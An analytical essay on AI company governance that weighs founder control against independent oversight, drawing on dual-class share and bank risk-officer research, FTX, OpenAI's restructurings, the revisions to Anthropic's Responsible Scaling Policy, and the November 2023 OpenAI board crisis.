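Patents followed a different pattern from valuations, as firms that adopted dual-class shares kept producing more of them. Kim and colleagues explain both results with a model in which founders work harder if they know that shareholders can't dismiss them once the hard work is done. But in the model, the longer founders stay, the more they can run the company for their own benefit. Protection from dismissal is an advantage of founder control that might apply to safety too. A founder could hesitate to put years into safety research if impatient investors might remove them before it produced results. Kim and colleagues warn that expiry dates for founder control could weaken founders' incentives from the start.

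However, Kim and colleagues also found that among firms with slow sales growth, which may need to cut back, mature dual-class firms adjusted their investment less to their opportunities than single-class firms did. They think entrenched founders want to preserve what they have built, which resembles escalation of commitment. An AI founder with secure control and the same attachment might find it hard to abandon a line of research that had become dangerous.

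The special stock held by Anthropic's founders works much like dual-class shares. The company has just gone public, so it is at the stage when investors have tended to value founder control most. If the founders give away most of their equity, as they have pledged, the gap between their votes and their financial stake will grow. In the dual-class studies, a wider gap is bad for shareholders, but it could help safety because a founder with fewer shares has less to lose from a halt.

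### Chief risk officers in banks

Banks offer the best evidence on independent risk officers, because banks have had such officers for decades and the financial crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and active.

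Banks whose risk functions scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on their worst days of the year. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a stronger risk function in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. The proposed explanation is that traders and executives are happy to take risks that earn steady profits for years before causing a large loss, and a risk officer with enough standing can stop them.

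The main objection is that a cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli's statistical methods account for lasting differences between banks, but a bank that became more cautious could have given its risk officer more power and made safer loans at the same time.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared US banks' share returns and profitability during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar features of good governance, such as having many independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

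A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to take bad news to the person with the most reason to play it down. One who reports directly to the board can raise the problem there even if the chief executive disagrees. However, banks chose these reporting lines themselves, and all the results come from one crisis. Returns during the crisis also mainly measure shareholders' losses. Returns are a better guide to public harm at a bank than at most companies, because losses that wipe out a bank's shareholders can also fall on depositors and taxpayers, but returns leave out much of the damage.

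In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed more than 150 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later became notorious. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default.

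They proposed two mechanisms. First, risk officers aimed to get the best return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a clever way to do that, so the officers sometimes promoted products they might have been expected to question. Second, there was a kind of moral licensing, in which traders worried less about risk once their bank had someone whose job was to worry about it.

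Pernell and her colleagues may have partly reversed cause and effect, because a bank that planned to expand into complicated products had an obvious reason to hire a risk officer first. Derivatives can also reduce risk if a bank uses them as insurance, so holding more of them doesn't always make a bank more dangerous. But their result is hard to dismiss, particularly because it suggests how an overseer could make a company less safe.

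These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Pernell and her colleagues mainly studied whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, and Aebi and his colleagues looked at its access to the board. A bank can appoint a risk officer to please its regulators but give that person little power, and its traders may still become less careful. On this reading, the appointment does harm if people rely on protection that the officer can't provide.

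Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the standing that seems to help, but the board normally learns of the officer's decisions only after they are made. If staff come to assume that anything the officer approves is safe, the officer will also face a version of the problem that Pernell and her colleagues described.

### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is the extreme case of a company with almost no controls and a founder who declared an altruistic mission. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away. When the company collapsed in November 2022, billions of dollars of customers' money was missing. FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, use customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

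FTX's bankruptcy record shows that few controls constrained its founder. John Ray, who took over as chief executive and had earlier overseen the winding-up of Enron, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. FTX had no accurate list of its own bank accounts, and supervisors approved payments by replying with emojis in an online chat. Its software secretly exempted Alameda from the rule that automatically closed other customers' losing positions. Ray's team added in a report filed in April 2023 that the group had no internal audit function.

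Internal auditors with access to the bank accounts would have had a good chance of finding the missing money, and an active board could at least have asked about Alameda. Neither would have needed to know whether Bankman-Fried's altruism was real. It either failed to stop him or was a pretense that fooled customers, investors and many people who shared his stated beliefs.

But one fraud can't settle the general question. People remember FTX because it failed, and nobody has counted the founders with a similar mission and equally weak controls who did nothing wrong. Most of the worry about AI founders is also that they will make honest mistakes about uncertain evidence, and taking customers' deposits was not an honest mistake. Formal controls don't reliably prevent fraud either, since Enron had a board, an outside auditor and a large risk department.

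FTX is a counterexample to the strong claim that a founder's declared mission makes ordinary controls unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI look very different from FTX in this respect, since both publish safety policies and have working boards.

### Putting the two records together

None of the studies of founder-led firms or risk officers directly tests whether a founder's commitment to safety can replace independent oversight. A direct test would compare the harm done to outsiders by founder-led companies with and without a strong independent risk function.

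These studies suggest that founders and overseers are good at different things. Founders invest heavily and hold to a plan that others doubt, and at least in large companies shareholders have gained from this. Founders are weaker at monitoring and at judging their own prospects realistically, which are the skills an overseer is supposed to supply. A founder with these weaknesses could be willing to stop a dangerous release and have the authority to do it, but fail to see the need. Bennett and colleagues' finding about founders who stayed on as owners suggests that a company can have someone else manage it without losing the founder, though running a factory better is easier than overseeing an AI laboratory.

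The evidence from banks favours a risk officer who has high standing and reports directly to the board. It doesn't support appointing a risk officer without making other changes. If a founder won't accept an officer with that standing and access, hiring a weaker one may be worse than hiring none.

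## Whether commitment holds under fundraising and competition

Founders usually make safety promises early, when the company is small and has little to lose by keeping them. Nobody has tracked these promises across AI companies as researchers have tracked risk-taking at banks. But the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have made enough promises since 2010 to compare with what they did later, when they needed billions of dollars and faced close competitors.

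### One safety-minded company after another

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought the company in 2014, which worried people outside Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly would not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December.

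Several people who left OpenAI went on to found rival companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced xAI that July. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

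Critics say that each of these foundings added a competitor to the race its founders feared. Let $m$ be the chance that the new company, and not somebody else, builds the first system able to cause a catastrophe. Let $c$ be how much its greater care would then lower the risk, and $a$ the risk added by having one more competitor. The founding makes the world safer only if

$$m \times c > a.$$

If the company has a one-in-five chance of winning the race and would lower the risk by 5 percentage points if it won, then $m \times c$ is 0.01. Founding the company does net harm if the faster race adds more than one percentage point of risk. However, $a$ could be negative if rivals copy the new company's safety practices.

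OpenAI fits the critics' charge best. Its founders had wanted to keep Google from winning the AI race, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a reason to hurry. Within six months, Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to move faster. Musk's company also has little defense against the charge. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

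The charge is weaker against Anthropic. The race had begun before its founders left OpenAI, and developers with no particular safety mission, such as Meta, would have joined it anyway. Anthropic also gave its rivals a safety framework to copy, the RSP. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since the first RSP, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. But in 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic told prospective investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this would also have had a reason to fund Anthropic's rivals generously.

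Whether a founding was worthwhile depends heavily on $c$, which shrinks if the new company becomes less careful as it grows.

### DeepMind inside Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they reportedly got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google called off the talks in 2021.

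DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power, because the company lost £477 million in 2019 and only its parent company was likely to keep covering losses of that size. They evidently did not think their own good intentions were enough, since they spent years asking for outside governance. But they had given up the power to insist on it when they sold the company.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis, who had once sought a ban on military use and by then ran Google's main AI research, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He may have sincerely concluded that democracies needed the technology, but he was still publicly arguing for fewer restrictions on his employer.

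### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, of which it eventually received about $130 million. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than donors were likely to give.

In 2019 they therefore created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investment. The company capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and reportedly another $10 billion in 2023.

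The profit cap became an obstacle when OpenAI needed still more money. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a much larger round in 2025, could hold back $10 billion or more if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation without profit caps. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors and received a stake of about 26%.

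OpenAI needed the capital at each step, since nobody could have built its later models with $130 million. The Foundation arguably did well financially too, because a quarter of a very valuable company may be worth more than a share of profits above a cap that investors might never reach. But the terms OpenAI's founders offered the public in 2019 lasted only until large investors made their money conditional on new ones. Only the non-profit's control survived, after two public officials with legal power over the change had reviewed it.

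### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead a new team, Superalignment, and solve the main technical problems within four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over four years. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be only $0.2 / 2^4$, or 1.25%, of the total after four years. OpenAI also announced no schedule for handing over the computing power and no outsider to check that it did so.

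The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing several unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Former staff may have wanted to make OpenAI look bad, but Leike's public account fits theirs. Chips running safety experiments can't also train the next product or serve customers, so keeping such a promise means continually giving up computing power that the business could use.

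### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said it would pause development and release if it reached a new capability level before it had the safeguards for that level. It told the public that it would not build or release a model that could do catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

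This promise had an exception from the start. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

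Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but moved the more demanding future ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

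An appendix to Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, sets out when the company will still tie its conduct to that of its competitors. In the appendix's table, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead with a highly capable model | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
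| Its competitors are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | "strong evidence" of the improvement | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

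None of these commitments promises a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic's founders have said they fear. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second commitment. Anthropic also judges for itself whether each condition applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In the appendix, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the people in charge at the time.

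### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also gave reasons from its experience with the policy. Its capability thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models existed before they finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently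 not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer defence in his own name. He had helped METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so he could not serve as an outside reviewer under Anthropic's rules.

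Karnofsky said he had never meant these policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to give lawmakers tested practices to adopt, and to help people agree about the risks. The first aim had partly succeeded. Protecting Claude against people seeking help with biological weapons took effort from many departments with other priorities, and he doubted they would have managed it without a public goal.

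The later safeguards had the opposite effect. Staff saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves within about two years without drastically slowing the company, perhaps for years. They could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

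He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. For a long time, a company might be unable to show that its models were safe or convince others that they were dangerous. If it paused during that time, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. Some of them would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone was right, but they depended on politics and the state of the evidence, and he could not define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

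Critics asked why Anthropic had not waited to change the promise until it was about to constrain the company. Karnofsky answered that changing it early and explaining why would set a better example than dropping it at the last moment, and that the old policy was already distorting the company's work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for letting people think the commitment was firmer than it was, and took much of the responsibility for rewriting the policy himself.

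Much of Karnofsky's argument is persuasive, particularly his account of how a heavy penalty distorts measurement. It largely fits the experiments on motivated reasoning, and he felt the pressure himself. His remedy was to remove the penalty. Another would have been to let someone without a stake decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. He also conceded that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write good reports and that it relies on staff who believe in its aims, so it depends more on commitment than the old policy did.

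### The replies

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They thought that once Anthropic could not meet its future standards, it could pause and fall behind, drop the promise openly, or keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that it was adding little to the danger. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, because they thought an honest policy was better than one the company wouldn't follow. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

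They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They thought other companies might also weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. In their view, Anthropic was still evaluating its own work, and it could fairly easily have committed to getting the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability, but did not.

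Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, doubted that the new Risk Reports would be worth much, but after reading the August 2026 report he wrote that he had been wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he said that Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and had admitted more mistakes than he expected. His assessment assumed that the company wasn't quietly leaving out the worst. He still did not expect Anthropic to slow down on its own.

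The other new document, a public list of safety goals, has also had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological and chemical weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders competing for rewards. But Anthropic chose this goal because it was achievable, and decided for itself whether it had succeeded.

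### A sound update or drift

A founder should change safety policies as this fast-moving technology develops, but a series of changes that each have a respectable reason can together remove the limits that hinder the company. A single change can look like a sensible update or part of this drift, so outsiders have to examine when the company made it, what reasons it had, and whether its other changes tightened or loosened its policies.

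Version 3.0 did well on some of these points. Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it had declared any model over the later thresholds. Karnofsky had argued for the change since early 2025, and two researchers at another organisation mostly agreed with it after some resistance.

The timing is less reassuring in another respect. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing the threshold and keeping only a higher one. Similarly, in May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and announced that it had reached that level. Anthropic explained that few employees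 could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to harm, which may be right but would have been more convincing a year earlier.

Most of the reasons were also old. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and anyone could have foreseen that some might not stop. Karnofsky himself said that the poor prospects for strong regulation were not a recent discovery. The vagueness of the tests was a better reason, because Anthropic learned about it by using the policy, but it could equally justify a wider safety margin or an outside judge.

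Some revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and in July it committed to disclosing when it had cut something from the public version. Across the revisions, Anthropic has promised to explain more while weakening its commitment to stop. The explanations are useful, but they can prevent a catastrophe only if someone who reads them is able to act.

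A company could make drift easier to detect by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten a rule or restore one it had dropped. The competitor conditions partly do this. It could also ask people with no stake in the company to approve any change that makes stopping less likely. At Anthropic the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

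Even if version 3.0 was a sound update, outsiders had relied on a promise that the company could withdraw, and it did so in less than three years. Such a promise protects the public about as well as the founders' current judgement does. The founders would face some embarrassment for breaking it, but the promise can't stop them if they decide it was a mistake.

### The August Risk Report

The new policy was soon tested. Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, provided that AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the doubling looks likely to lead to more acceleration.

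In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

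METR was allowed to read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's previous report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one of the private report's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR thought the public version understated the speed-up. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been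 crossed by then.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it would have led readers to think the company was well below a threshold it had effectively reached. The auditing experiments give reason to expect this kind of slant, which doesn't require anyone to lie. METR could correct it only because Anthropic had let it see the private figures.

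METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential material, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

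Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was Anthropic's first RSO and held the post again by November 2026, defended the cuts but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress could make the race worse. But competition has now given the company a reason both to reject a binding pause and to withhold the evidence that outsiders would need to argue for one. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

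On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company may have been waiting for a fuller report, but the news first appeared in its share prospectus, where misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

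These events partly support Karnofsky. He predicted that honesty would be easier once admitting to a dangerous capability no longer meant stopping, and Anthropic declared the threshold met while the evidence was still debatable. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait.

They also show that, since the change, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, and at least one outside review of this work, but no longer to a halt. Twenty days later Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. That counts against the harshest version of the drift argument, since the founder did more than his policy required. But the pause did not cover training new models or using them inside the company, where AI speeds up AI research.

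### Employees and suppliers

Public benefit status and special shares protect founders mainly from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that these protections leave employees and large suppliers able to push an AI company towards profit, even without controlling any board votes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" for a similar slide towards profit at ordinary companies, which happens even if most shareholders have moral concerns.

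Employees have power over an AI company because a few hundred researchers may account for most of its value, and they can leave. If the company pays them partly in shares, a long safety delay costs them money. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at the time.

Suppliers have influence because advanced AI needs more computing power than almost any company can build for itself. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main source of computing. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Taking away a supplier's vote does little to reduce its influence if the company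 can't train its next model without that supplier.

Large computing contracts also put pressure on Anthropic's founders, even if nobody threatens them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

The need for money has already changed at least one of Amodei's positions. In a 2025 memo to staff, which WIRED published, he said Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He disliked the idea and was candid about its drawbacks, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He reasoned that others would take the money if Anthropic did not, and that a company without it could not stay at the frontier, an argument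 similar to the case for version 3.0.

The Harvard argument doesn't hold for every employee. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published the pledge on weapons that it later dropped. Anthropic probably attracts more people like these than most companies, and it shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who are well placed to notice if the public version is too reassuring. But they also own, or hope to own, shares in the company they would be criticising.

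## Whether an overseer can overrule a founder: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The following Wednesday it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. They had noticed what they thought was a serious problem and acted on it, but they couldn't prevent his return.

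The crisis is the best available test of that last condition, but it was a harsher test than most overseers would face because the directors were trying to remove a popular chief executive, not hold back a model. Staff who would quit over the loss of their leader might only complain if a release were delayed by three months.

### A board with almost complete legal power

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the board's position in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company that employed the staff and built the models. The non-profit's directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone, not to investors. The company told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held a 49%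 stake, but could not vote the directors out.

Three of the board's six members were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. These outsiders apparently had little or no financial interest in the company, but they needed a founder's vote for a majority. Sutskever voted with them, and Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the vote to fire Altman was 4–0.

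### Five days

Altman learned in a video call at noon on Friday that he was no longer chief executive or a director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning and said publicly that it would keep working with OpenAI under Murati.

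In private, Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's employees, according to California Insider. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also campaigned for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board on his behalf. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

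Sutskever later testified that the directors also met Anthropic, a rival, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he was not excited by the idea but that other directors were more supportive. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly denied this and said she had not arranged the call.

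On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, along with colleagues who wanted to follow them.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter on Monday saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

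The staff had a financial reason to sign. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that would have valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company collapsed. Nobody can say how many signed for the money, how many out of loyalty, and how many because their colleagues did.

The board gave way by Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024.

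### What the directors said under oath

The public learned much more about the directors' reasons in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit's mission to enrich themselves, and his lawyers used the firing as evidence.

Toner said there was no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her describing a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also mentioned complaints from two of his senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes" (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

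The directors' best-known example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said she found out from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence would be weak on its own, but it agrees with Toner's.

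Murati gave the most serious evidence about safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that, according to Murati, Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth. If she was right, the chief executive had misled a senior colleague about a check meant to catch dangerous models.

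Sutskever had collected much of the directors' evidence in a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote.

Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, had not tried to deceive the board, and felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all described him as deceptive or misleading, he disagreed with them.

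Most of these witnesses had some reason to slant their accounts. Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. But Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, so he stood to lose a lot by damaging the company. Four people who disagreed about what to do with Altman still gave similar accounts of him, which makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as a personal grudge.

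The verdict does not settle who was right. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure (Fortune, 2026) and did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The trial was useful mainly because people who had said little in 2023 testified under oath.

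### Whether safety was the cause

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. The lawyers blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The lawyers had access to staff and internal documents, which is a good reason to take their conclusion seriously. But two of the new directors oversaw the review, and OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

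Fried and Reiter think that safety was at least part of the reason the board fired Altman. They rely mostly on press reports that the directors worried about how quickly and secretively he was releasing products. They also mention a clash between Altman and Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They admit that the directors may have had other motives, or may simply have disliked him.

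The lawyers could be right that there was no safety dispute in the ordinary sense, and the directors could also be right that they were unable to oversee safety. The directors fired Altman because they didn't believe what he told them, and no witness described them firing him because a particular model was about to do harm. But they depended on him for much of what they knew about safety. Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety in his memo, writing that Altman had created an environment that was not conducive to developing safe AI.

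### Could any board have beaten Altman?

People who doubt that independent oversight can work conclude from the crisis that no board can overrule a popular founder. OpenAI's directors had the formal power they needed to remove Altman, but the staff, the investors and the company that supplied OpenAI's computing backed him, and he was reinstated within five days.

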